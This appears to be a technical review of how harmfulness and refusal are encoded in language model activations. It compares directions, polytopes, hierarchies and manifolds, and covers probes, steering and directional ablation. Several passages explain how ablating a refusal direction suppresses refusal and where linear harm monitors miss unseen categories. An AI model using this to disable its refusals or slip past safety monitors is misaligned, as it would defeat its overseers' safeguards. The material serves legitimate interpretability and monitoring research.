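# Is harmfulness a direction, a region or a hierarchy in model representations?

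## Four candidate shapes for a harmful concept inside a model

Large language models are neural networks that generate text one small piece at a time. While processing a request, a model computes long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these networks, examine those numbers for signs of what the request is about. The numbers differ between harmful and harmless requests, so a monitor could use them to flag a dangerous request before the model starts to answer, and an engineer could alter them to make the model more or less likely to refuse.

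How well either works depends on the shape of the difference. Researchers have described it as a straight direction, a region with a boundary, a hierarchy with general harm above specific kinds, and a curved surface. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) find no accepted theory of how language models organise meaning, and they list directions, hierarchies and curved surfaces among the competing proposals.

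### From a prompt to an activation

A model first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. A vector here is an ordered list of numbers, typically a thousand or more, so it also marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer on the vector xᵢ of token number i as two additions:

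x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention step, Attn, brings in information from the token itself and from the tokens before it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, and both steps add to it. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation, or hidden state, written h. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

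Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate the process with the word "bank". Its starting vector is the same in every sentence, but attention shifts it towards the riverbank sense if "mud" and "fish" appear nearby.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so it matters at which position a researcher reads the activation. The activation at the first word of a request contains nothing about the rest. The request's last token is the earliest position at which the model has processed the whole request. Chat software then appends a template, a few formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. The model's answer begins right after the template's last token. The activations at the request's last token and the template's last token carry different information, although the model has processed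 the whole request by both positions.

Beckmann and Queloz use the training task to explain why we might expect to find concepts in these vectors. Many phrasings in many languages call for similar continuations, so a model predicts better if it maps them to one internal feature. Their main example is a feature that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, which was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

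### Harmful, refused, and labelled harmful

A chat model can refuse a harmless request and comply with a harmful one, so an internal signal of harm need not be the signal that produces refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the two signals separate directions, measuring harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the last token of the chat template that follows it. One reason for choosing these positions, according to their online summary of the paper, was that deleting the template tokens after a harmful request made refusal much rarer. The two directions can be close to perpendicular. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

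Researchers use these names loosely. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) at one point uses "harmfulness direction" for a vector whose suppression makes refusal less likely, which is a refusal direction in the sense used here.

"Harmful" means whatever is labelled harmful in the dataset used, and datasets label different kinds of object. *BeaverTails* (2023), a widely used collection with 14 harm categories, labels question-answer pairs. *CourtGuard* (2026) traces many conflicts between safety classifiers and benchmark labels to this choice, since a dangerous question with a responsible answer counts as safe in one dataset and harmful in another. In the corpus behind *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of the prompts are labelled malicious, but only 3.7% of the prompt-response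 pairs (1,535 of 41,944) are harmful.

People also label the same content differently. The BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed on the overall safety label 81.68% of the time. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabeled prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset, changing 15.2% of them from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Labels also depend on which written definition is used. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares six definitions on the same conversations, and for non-violent crime, each pair of definitions conflicts on 209 to 587 conversations per thousand.

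Harmfulness labels can also correlate with something trivial, such as punctuation. Harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, all end with a full stop, while most of the harmless instructions in the Alpaca dataset do not. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, notes that punctuation alone separates the two sets almost perfectly, and removes it before taking any measurements. A study that skips this step may find a direction that separates the sets cleanly but tracks full stops rather than harmfulness.

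### The basic tools

The simplest way to get a direction is the difference in means, which is the average activation on the harmful examples minus the average on the harmless ones.

r = mean(h over harmful) − mean(h over harmless)

Arditi and colleagues did this subtraction with 128 training examples per class, for every layer and every template token after the request. They kept the vector that worked best at switching refusal on and off. Subtraction always returns a vector, whatever shape the two sets of points have, so the existence of r is not evidence that harmfulness is a direction.

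A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, and flags the input if the sum exceeds a threshold b. The weights w can be, for example, the difference in means or weights learned by training on labelled examples.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC covers all thresholds, so it can be high even when detection is poor at the strict thresholds a deployed monitor needs. Llorente-Saguer tested a nine-billion-parameter safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94. It caught 30% of harmful prompts when the threshold allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless ones.

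Probes show that information is present. To learn whether the model's later computation uses it, researchers change the activation while the model runs, which they call steering. The usual form adds a multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + αr

Directional ablation instead removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With r̂ for r rescaled to length 1,

h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

Arditi and colleagues add the vector at one layer, but ablate it at every layer and token so that the model can never rebuild it.

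A layer seems to hold more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. This arrangement is called superposition, and the last tool, the sparse autoencoder, is designed to deal with it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large learned set. Its training penalises both errors in rebuilding the activation and the total amount of feature activity, so most features stay at zero. Beckmann and Queloz caution that these features sometimes split one concept into several or capture statistical artefacts.

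### The four shapes

**A direction with a threshold.** An input is harmful if w·h > b. The boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to w, with harmful activations on one side. This applies the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode high-level concepts as directions, to harm. In its full form, the hypothesis also implies that moving an activation along w should change the concept and leave unrelated ones alone.

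**A region.** Each flat boundary cuts the space into two half-spaces, and a safe region can be the overlap of several:

S = { h : φₖ·h ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K }

Each φₖ is a direction and each ξₖ is a limit. An input is unsafe if it breaks at least one of the K limits. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) call the region inside all K limits the safety polytope. A polytope is the many-dimensional version of a polygon. The safe region could also be a ball, containing every h within some distance ρ of a centre c: ‖h − c‖ ≤ ρ. The idea that concepts are regions is older than language models, and Pierucci and colleagues trace it to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors.

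Chen and colleagues pass h through a learned layer that sets negative values to zero before they apply their limits. A face that is flat after this layer can be bent in the original activation space, so the number of faces in a fitted polytope depends partly on the layer.

**A hierarchy.** Here general concepts sit above their special cases. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the linear hypothesis to trees of this kind. The condition, as Choe and colleagues put it in their conference slides, is that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". Carried over to harm, it would read

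v(fraud) = v(harm) + d(fraud), with v(harm)·d(fraud) = 0

so that every kind of harm shares a common part and adds a refinement at right angles to it. Their evidence concerns nouns in the model Gemma-2B, and it comes from the vectors that score candidate next words. Whether activations for whole requests follow the same rule is a further question. Another version places the tree in hyperbolic space, a negatively curved space with ample room for branching, and uses distance from the origin to represent how specific a concept is.

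**A curved manifold.** A manifold is a smooth surface of low dimension inside the larger space. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, describe it by a map s that turns a few coordinates u into an activation:

M = { s(u) : u in a space of k dimensions }, with k far below the dimension of h

Their running example is the days of the week, whose average activations in Llama 3.1 8B lie in calendar order around a loop. This example is now disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits it with a curve constructed to pass exactly through the seven daily averages, so the curve is little evidence about the space between the days. Harm poses an extra difficulty because a harm manifold needs a coordinate, perhaps severity, and the correct order along it isn't known in advance, as it is for the days of the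 week.

### Eight points on a plane

Suppose an activation had only two entries, x and y. The table gives eight invented requests and two scores for each.

| Request | Point (x, y) | Score 3x − y | Score x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | (1, 3) | 0 | 4 |
| Harmless | (3, 1) | 8 | 4 |
| Harmless | (3, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Weapons | (5, 0) | 15 | 5 |
| Weapons | (6, 1) | 17 | 7 |
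| Fraud | (0, 5) | −5 | 5 |
| Fraud | (1, 6) | −3 | 7 |

For the harmless and weapons requests alone, the means are (1.75, 1.75) and (5.5, 0.5). Their difference, (3.75, −1.25), points the same way as (3, −1), and the score 3x − y with a threshold of 12 separates the classes perfectly. The rule x > 4 also separates them perfectly, and its direction is 18° away, so the data do not determine a single direction. In real activations, directions that separate the classes can be much further apart. Llorente-Saguer read the same layer in two ways, once from the last token and once from the largest value of each entry across the request, and obtained directions 73° apart. Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other reading.

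When fraud requests are added, they get the lowest scores in the table on the weapons direction, so a monitor built from weapons data would rate them safer than any of the harmless requests. Refitting on all the harmful points gives the direction (1, 1) and the score x + y. Its AUROC is 0.875, because the harmful request scores higher in 14 of the 16 harmful-harmless pairs. However, any threshold high enough to avoid flagging the harmless request at (3, 3) misses half of the harmful ones.

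No other line separates the harmful points from the harmless ones. The harmless point (3, 3) lies midway between a weapons request at (5, 0) and a fraud request at (1, 6), so under any weights its score is the average of theirs. If both of them exceed a threshold, it does too. A polygon can separate the points. The square with x and y both between −1 and 4 contains all the harmless points and none of the harmful ones, with the weapons requests beyond its right side and the fraud requests above its top. A circle of radius 3 around (1.5, 1.5) also separates them.

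The same points also pass the test for a hierarchy. If the mean of all harmful points, (3, 3), represents harm in general, the weapons mean differs from it by (2.5, −2.5). The dot product of these two vectors is 7.5 − 7.5 = 0, so they are perpendicular. But whenever two category means have equal length, their average is perpendicular to the difference between them, so the test supports a hierarchy only if the researcher estimates the general vector separately from the special cases. The points also fit a smooth curve, since one can be drawn through any eight points.

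The accounts also overlap by definition. A direction with a threshold defines a half-space, which is both a region and a polytope with one face. Park and colleagues build their hierarchy out of directions. A small enough patch of a smooth surface is nearly flat, so a direction describes it well over short distances. The accounts differ on how many faces the boundary needs, whether the directions for different harms have a fixed relation to one another, and over what distance a flat approximation stays accurate.

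### Three meanings of "cone"

The word "cone" appears in work on three of these shapes, with a different meaning in each. Wollschläger and colleagues use it for a set of directions. They look for perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N with non-negative weights, not all zero, controls refusal. These combinations form a refusal cone, and each is a vector to add or remove.

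Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, class an activation as unsafe if it falls inside a cone. Like Chen and colleagues, they encode the activation first. The cone has a tip a, a central axis φ and an opening angle α, and an activation is inside it if the line from the tip to that activation makes an angle of less than α with the axis. At α = 90° the cone becomes a half-space, so a direction with a threshold is a special case of this shape.

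The entailment cone belongs to hierarchies. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, retrained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so that each special case falls inside a cone behind its general concept. The half-angle of the cone at a point q is

ω(q) = arcsin( 0.2 / (√κ ‖q‖) )

where κ sets the curvature of the space and ‖q‖ grows with distance from the origin. Concepts near the origin get wide cones and can cover many special cases. The training imposes an order running outwards from safe text through safe images and unsafe text to unsafe images, which puts unsafe content inside cones that belong to safe content. Under a cone constraint, by contrast, lying inside the cone is what makes an activation unsafe.

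### What each account predicts

If harmfulness is a direction, a linear probe should do about as well on fresh data as any more flexible classifier. If it is a region with several faces, a flexible classifier should do better, by a margin that grows as the data cover more kinds of harm, and different faces should respond to different kinds. If it is a hierarchy, one probe can still detect harm in general well, and the probes for specific categories should differ from it by components perpendicular to it. If it is a manifold, a linear probe may separate harmful from harmless inputs well but still misplace inputs along the curve.

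Accuracy on the training data can't show which of these shapes is correct. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to 100 examples per class in models whose activations have roughly a thousand dimensions or more, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can fit almost any labelling of 200 points. Distinguishing between the shapes requires held-out data, preferably from another source.

Steering distinguishes more clearly between the candidate shapes. Wollschläger and colleagues require that adding more of a refusal direction steadily raises the probability of refusal, and that ablating it removes refusal while leaving responses to harmless inputs unchanged. A harmfulness direction should meet equivalent requirements. A region calls for a conditional correction. Chen and colleagues leave an activation unchanged while it is within every limit, and otherwise look for the smallest change that brings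 it back inside, so the correction depends on which limit it crossed.

A good test for a hierarchy is to steer the model between sibling concepts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) explains that, on Park and colleagues' account, steering from bird to fish should change the kind of animal without changing the probability of "animal". If harmfulness is a hierarchy, steering from fraud to weapons should likewise leave the overall level of harm unchanged. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) treats this kind of consistency as a stronger test than recovering a parent concept from its children.

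On the manifold account, steering should go wrong at intermediate strengths, because a straight path between two points on a curved surface leaves the surface. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering along a straight line moved a model's numerical predictions from an average of 300 towards 700. At 500, the predictions had the intended average but were spread far too widely. Wurgaft and colleagues instead interpolate the coordinates u and map the result back through s, which keeps the path on the surface.

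The four accounts differ most in what they predict for a harm category absent from the training data. A true harmfulness direction should detect the new harm at the old threshold, and the general vector of a hierarchy should too, although no category probe would. A manifold gives reason to expect detection only if the new harm falls between known ones on the same surface. For regions, detection depends on what the boundary encloses. A closed region around safe states flags anything unfamiliar, including harmless requests, whereas Uehara and colleagues' cones enclose known harms and pass everything else. On the plane above, a new harm at (−3, −3) would fall outside both the square and the circle, but its x + y score of −6 would rank it as the safest request.

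## What theory predicts about directions, hierarchies and curved surfaces

Most theoretical work on concept geometry concerns the last step of a language model, which turns an activation into probabilities for the next token. The equation for this step is simple enough to prove theorems about. The theorems cover concepts in general, such as gender or "animal", so they apply to harm only if it meets their assumptions.

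### Why one concept has two directions

At the last layer, a model has an activation h for the text so far and a fixed vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The second vector is the token's unembedding vector. A token's probability grows with the dot product of the two:

P(y | h) = exp(h·γ(y)) / (sum of exp(h·γ(y′)) over all tokens y′)

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) used this equation to make the hypothesis precise. Researchers had used "linear" to mean that pairs such as king/queen and man/woman differ by a common direction, that a linear probe can measure a concept, or that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues start from the word pairs and derive the other two meanings. They also call two concepts causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Gender and language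 are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist.

Suppose that γ(queen) − γ(king) = a·p for some positive number a, and that every other male-female pair gives a positive multiple of the same direction p. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum, which leaves

log [P(queen | h) / P(king | h)] = h·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = a(h·p)

The log-odds of the female word are therefore a linear probe with weights p. Adding a steering vector v to h changes these log-odds by a(v·p). A clean steering vector for gender must have v·p > 0, and v·q = 0 for the direction q of every separable concept, so that the language, for example, stays the same.

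The probe and the steering vector for a concept can point in different directions. In two dimensions, suppose the probe for gender is p = (1, 0) and the probe for language is q = (1, 1). Adding p would also change the language, because p·q = 1. The vector v = (1, −1) changes only gender, and it lies 45° away from p.

Park and colleagues relate a concept's probe to its steering vector by changing the inner product, the rule that defines angles and lengths. Under their causal inner product, separable concepts are perpendicular by definition, and each concept's probe and steering vector coincide. They estimate this inner product from the covariance of the token vectors, which gives v = Cov(γ)⁻¹p, where v is the steering vector, p is the probe and γ is a token vector. Training gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product, because multiplying all token vectors by an invertible matrix and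 all final activations by its inverse transpose can change the angles but leaves every probability the same.

The theory was tested on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, each concept's word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. A French-Spanish direction computed from word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages. Steering the prompt "Long live the" along the gender direction made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

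Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that interpretability studies often switch between these objects without saying so. In their example, a refusal experiment, Arditi and colleagues add the difference in means as a displacement, whose length matters, and then project out the line it spans, which depends only on its orientation. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but want researchers to state which changes of coordinates a claim should hold under. The cosine of 0.16 between harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS needs the same clarification, because it measures an angle under one inner product. The size of that angle does not by itself show how steering along one direction would affect the other concept.

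In the middle layers, where researchers usually steer, ordinary directions interfere with one another. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes, such as soft-hard and beautiful-ugly, in Llama models. Steering a word along one axis also shifted the model's ratings of that word on other axes, roughly in proportion to the cosine between each axis and the steered one. A harmfulness direction obtained by subtraction could likewise include some general badness or danger.

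### Categories as simplices, hierarchies as right angles

Concepts such as "about an animal" and "about fraud" have no natural opposite, unlike "male". Choe and colleagues extended the theory to such concepts by requiring, for example, that steering towards "animal" leave the odds between different animals unchanged. If ℓ(animal) is the steering vector, the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" change by ℓ(animal)·(γ(cat) − γ(dog)), which must be zero. Every animal word therefore has the same dot product with ℓ(animal). This shared value sets a natural length for the concept's direction, making it a vector that researchers can add and subtract.

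The same requirement makes a parent's vector perpendicular to its child's offset. The offset ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) steers between mammals and other animals. Steering along ℓ(animal) must not affect that choice, so the two vectors are perpendicular under the causal inner product. The offset from animal to mammal is also perpendicular to the offset from mammal to dog.

Sibling categories form a simplex, which is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along it to make fish more probable would also change the odds between mammal and bird. The three vectors must therefore form a triangle, and in general k categories need k − 1 dimensions. The proof assumes that the categories are mutually exclusive and that the model can produce any mixture of them. If the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails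 met these conditions, the differences between their vectors would span 13 dimensions, and there would also be a single vector for harm in general. This simplex is a polytope whose corners represent categories, unlike a safety polytope, whose faces are limits on safe activations.

Choe and colleagues tested the theory on 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated each concept's vector in Gemma-2B from 70% of its words. The remaining words had projections of about 1 onto that vector, as predicted, while random words had projections of about 0. Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by an average of 5.13. The average change in log-odds between mammal and reptile words was only −0.06, although individual word pairs varied by about 1.2.

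The right angles are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis with emotions and with nonsense categories of unrelated objects. Joy was perpendicular to sadness, although they are opposites. The nonsense categories formed simplices, and so did animal categories when random numbers replaced the trained token vectors. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, two random directions are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. A parent vector averaged from its own children can also be perpendicular to their offsets by construction, as in the earlier example of points on a plane.

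Choe and colleagues anticipated part of this objection with a control. They replaced each parent with a random concept r, and the cosine moved far from zero. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this result is almost guaranteed. If a child vector c is nearly perpendicular to r, then (c − r)·r is about −‖r‖², which is never near zero.

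In a more convincing control, Choe and colleagues shuffled the token vectors among the words and drew separate word samples for parent and child, so that the parent's sample no longer contained the child's. The real vectors still formed right angles, while the shuffled ones had cosines of about −0.2. Siblings such as mammal and bird also had similar vectors in the real model but nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling. The component that siblings share is better evidence for a hierarchy than the right angles are. A study of harm categories would need the same control, with shuffled labels and separate samples for "harm" and "fraud".

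The choice of inner product matters here too. The right angles disappeared when Choe and colleagues used the ordinary dot product on the same token vectors, and studies of harm mostly use that product.

### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart derive a similar geometry from how often words appear near each other. They assume that words closer together in the WordNet tree co-occur more often. In word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector, co-occurrence largely determines the dot products between vectors, so the assumption fixes the geometry.

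A four-word example shows the effect. Suppose "assault" and "murder" belong to the violence branch, and "phishing" and "forgery" to the fraud branch. Each word's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other word in its branch and 0.2 with each word in the other branch. The matrix of these dot products has four perpendicular patterns, called eigenvectors. Each one's eigenvalue measures how much of the vectors' total squared length that pattern accounts for.

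| Pattern over (assault, murder, phishing, forgery) | Eigenvalue | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 | Shared by all four |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.1 | Violence against fraud |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | Within violence |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | Within fraud |

The broad split comes before the fine ones whenever words co-occur more within a branch than across branches. Nava and Wyart prove that broader splits also come before finer ones in full binary trees of any depth, if the co-occurrence measure is positive and falls with distance in the tree.

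They then sampled 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the predicted patterns with those in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's token vectors. Both matched the predictions much better than vectors with shuffled labels did, and the Gemma result held with either inner product. Vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence formula also reproduced the near-right angles between parents and offsets. The angles are therefore not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

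If the account extends to harm, a model could acquire a general harm direction, with finer directions beneath it that separate categories of harm, simply because texts about crime share vocabulary. The general direction would also respond to a news report about a murder, so a monitor based on it would partly detect the topic rather than how dangerous the request is. The evidence does not yet support extending the account to harm, because Nava and Wyart studied single words with one meaning each, and their theory does not cover how a transformer combines words in context.

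### Why trees fit in hyperbolic space

A tree in which every node has two children has 2ʳ nodes at depth r. In a Euclidean space of fixed dimension d, volume grows only as the d-th power of the radius, so deeper levels become crowded. Volume in hyperbolic space grows exponentially, like the number of nodes. At depth 10 the tree has 1,024 nodes, and a circle of radius 10 in the ordinary plane has a circumference of about 63, or 0.06 per node. In the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, the circumference is 2π·sinh(10), about 69,000, or 68 per node.

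The hyperboloid model is a convenient way to calculate in this space. It gives each point x an extra coordinate x₀ alongside its ordinary, "spatial" coordinates, here written as the vector x̄. At curvature −1 the points satisfy

−x₀² + ‖x̄‖² = −1, with x₀ > 0

and the distance between x and y is

d(x, y) = arccosh(x₀y₀ − x̄·ȳ)

The origin has x₀ = 1 and x̄ = 0. A point whose spatial part has length s has x₀ = √(1 + s²), so its distance from the origin is arccosh(√(1 + s²)), which equals arcsinh(s). The distance is 0.88 for s = 1 and 1.82 for s = 3, so tripling the spatial length roughly doubles the distance.

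In a tree, the only path between two siblings runs through their parent. Hyperbolic space approximates this because the direct path between siblings far from their parent is almost as long as the path through it. For example, if the parent is at the origin and the children are at s = 3 in perpendicular directions, where s is the length of a point's spatial coordinate vector in the hyperboloid model, the direct path is arccosh(10) = 2.99 and the path through the parent is 3.64. The direct path is therefore 82% as long. At s = 100 it is 93% as long, while in flat space it is 71% as long at any distance.

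Hyperbolic space therefore represents a large tree compactly. Lee and colleagues likewise describe the advantage of hyperbolic embeddings over Euclidean ones as efficiency in low dimensions. This advantage matters most when dimensions are scarce, so it should matter less in language models, which have thousands of dimensions.

### The same tree in flat space

In a small example tree, harm is the root, violence and fraud are below it, and weapons and abuse are below violence. Each of the four edges has its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and each node is located at the sum of the vectors on its path from the root.

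| Node | Harm-violence | Harm-fraud | Violence-weapons | Violence-abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weapons | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Abuse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The squared Euclidean distance between any two nodes equals the number of edges on the path between them. Weapons minus abuse is (0, 0, 1, −1), which has squared length 2, and the two nodes are two edges apart. Weapons minus fraud is (1, −1, 1, 0), which has squared length 3, and those nodes are three edges apart. This holds for every pair because subtraction cancels the edges that the two nodes' paths share, and by Pythagoras each remaining edge adds 1 to the squared length. *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (2016), a work on evolutionary trees, proves the general result for edges of any length.

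The square is necessary because ordinary distances can't fit this tree. Harm and weapons would be 2 apart and violence 1 from each, so violence would be the midpoint of the straight line between them. Violence would also be the midpoint between harm and abuse, so weapons and abuse would land on the same point, although they should be 2 apart. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), a study of an earlier language model, uses this argument to show that only unbranched chains embed exactly in flat space with ordinary distances.

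The same construction can include a general harm direction, which makes harm both a direction and a hierarchy. If we add a fifth perpendicular vector e to all five nodes and leave harmless content at the origin, the distances among the nodes do not change. A linear probe along e then gives 1 for every kind of harm and 0 for harmless content. The offset from harm to fraud is perpendicular to e, as Choe and colleagues' theory requires.

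A tree with N nodes needs N − 1 perpendicular edge vectors, so a few dozen harm categories would take up a small part of a 2,048-dimensional space. Much larger trees could fit if their vectors were only nearly perpendicular, though this would introduce small errors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a model can store and read linearly may be exponential in its number of neurons. Tree-like distances between hidden states would therefore not show that a model uses hyperbolic space. Choe and colleagues report finding no connection to hyperbolic geometry in their models. Models such as the retrained CLIP of Poppi and colleagues are hyperbolic because their designers built hyperbolic distance into the training.

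### Why graded concepts can bend

Some concepts have no natural categories. Days of the week form a cycle, and a straight line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends although they are neighbours. A circle keeps them adjacent but needs two dimensions. Lee and colleagues list several such cases in language models, including circles for days and months and spirals for numbers used in addition. They treat these cases as evidence against the strong form of the linear hypothesis, in which every feature is a single direction. However, a circle lies in a flat plane, and Yao and colleagues point out that it is compatible with a version of the hypothesis that lets a feature occupy several dimensions.

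Quantities that don't cycle can also have curved representations. Nava and Wyart cite earlier work in which the representations of words with continuous attributes, such as city names with a latitude and longitude, form smooth surfaces because words with nearby values co-occur more often.

Suppose harm has three levels of severity (mild, serious and extreme), each represented by a vector of length 1. The dot product is 0.6 between neighbouring levels and 0.36 between mild and extreme. The squared distance between unit vectors is 2 minus twice their dot product, so neighbouring levels are 0.89 apart. If the three levels lay on a line, mild and extreme would be 1.79 apart, but they are only 1.13 apart, so the path from mild to extreme turns sharply at serious.

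A linear probe would not reveal the bend, because "serious" falls exactly halfway when projected onto the line from mild to extreme, so the order is correct and the spacing even. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that positions along straight axes correlated with average human ratings of 360 words, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 on the weakest scale to more than 0.8 on the strongest. Those results are compatible with either a straight line or a gently curved one. Steering is more sensitive to the bend. In the example, the midpoint of the straight path from mild to extreme misses "serious" by 0.69, most of the length of a step.

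It is unclear whether severity is a single variable of this kind. Severity is ordered and not cyclic, so it gives no reason to expect a loop. But a request can be severe because many people could be hurt, because the damage would be permanent, or because the answer would supply a missing technical step. If these factors vary independently, representing them would take a surface with several coordinates. Severity may also be hard to compare across categories, since no obvious scale ranks a large fraud against a minor assault.

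### What remains undetermined about harm

Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of single output words. "This request is harmful" has no such pair, because it describes the input, and a model can represent it without producing any particular word next. Refusal comes closer to their definition, since it shows up in the first words of an answer.

Another obstacle is that the theorems cover only the last layer, whereas Lee and colleagues find that experiments tend to show the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, for reasons nobody has established. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* moves beyond the last layer by fitting a linear map from a specific concept at an earlier layer to its parent concept at a later one. It also handles names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". But a linear map can exist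 without the right angles in Choe and colleagues' theory.

Whether harm looks linear may also depend on how researchers define it. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy for black and white stones but 99% for "my stone" and "your stone". Probes for "violates the policy" and "could injure someone" could also differ in accuracy, even in the same model. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers who claim linearity specify the model, layer, feature and data, and say whether the model uses the information or merely contains it.

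Harm categories may not form a tree, since a phishing request belongs under both fraud and hacking. If fraud and hacking have perpendicular vectors, phishing can be represented by their sum. Squared distances between categories still match the number of edges separating them, even though the graph now contains a loop. Sums of directions can represent overlapping harms as easily as nested ones, and the theory does not predict which arrangement a model learns.

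## Where harmfulness can be read, and how it differs from refusal

Zhao and colleagues tested whether harmfulness and refusal are separate signals by comparing how activations group at the request's last token and at the template's last token.

### Requests where harm and refusal come apart

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal nearly coincide in ordinary data. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues looked at the exceptions, which are harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At each layer, they measured whether these exceptions were closer to the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused or the cluster of harmless requests that it answered.

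At the request's last token, harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless one. At the template's last token, the reverse was true for both. The researchers also checked every template token and the last few tokens of the request. In all the models, the request's last token was the only one where both kinds of request grouped by harmfulness.

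Zhao and colleagues note that the template's last token may also carry harmfulness, and that the model may refuse some harmless requests because it has misjudged them as harmful by that point. The clusters alone can't rule this out, so they had to intervene on the activations.

### Asking about harm while steering

Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction as the harmful cluster's centre minus the harmless cluster's centre. In Llama 2 it is about 84° from the refusal direction (a cosine of about 0.1). But adding either direction to the models' activations on a harmless request made them refuse it, so refusal rates can't show whether the two directions do different things.

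Their solution was a "reply inversion" task. The prompt restates the request, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No" normally goes with refusing, but here it is the correct answer for a harmless request. A push towards seeing harm and a push towards refusing should now have opposite effects. The slides for the paper give these examples:

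| Request | Answer without steering | Steering | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Add refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add refusal direction | No |

The second row is weak evidence, because "No" was already the answer. The fourth row is more informative, because adding the refusal direction turned "Certainly" into "No", and a push towards refusal is unlikely to make a bomb request look safer to the model. The direction probably raises the probability of words that models use to refuse. The harmfulness direction produces refusals in ordinary chat but "Certainly" in this task, so it does not simply favour one set of words.

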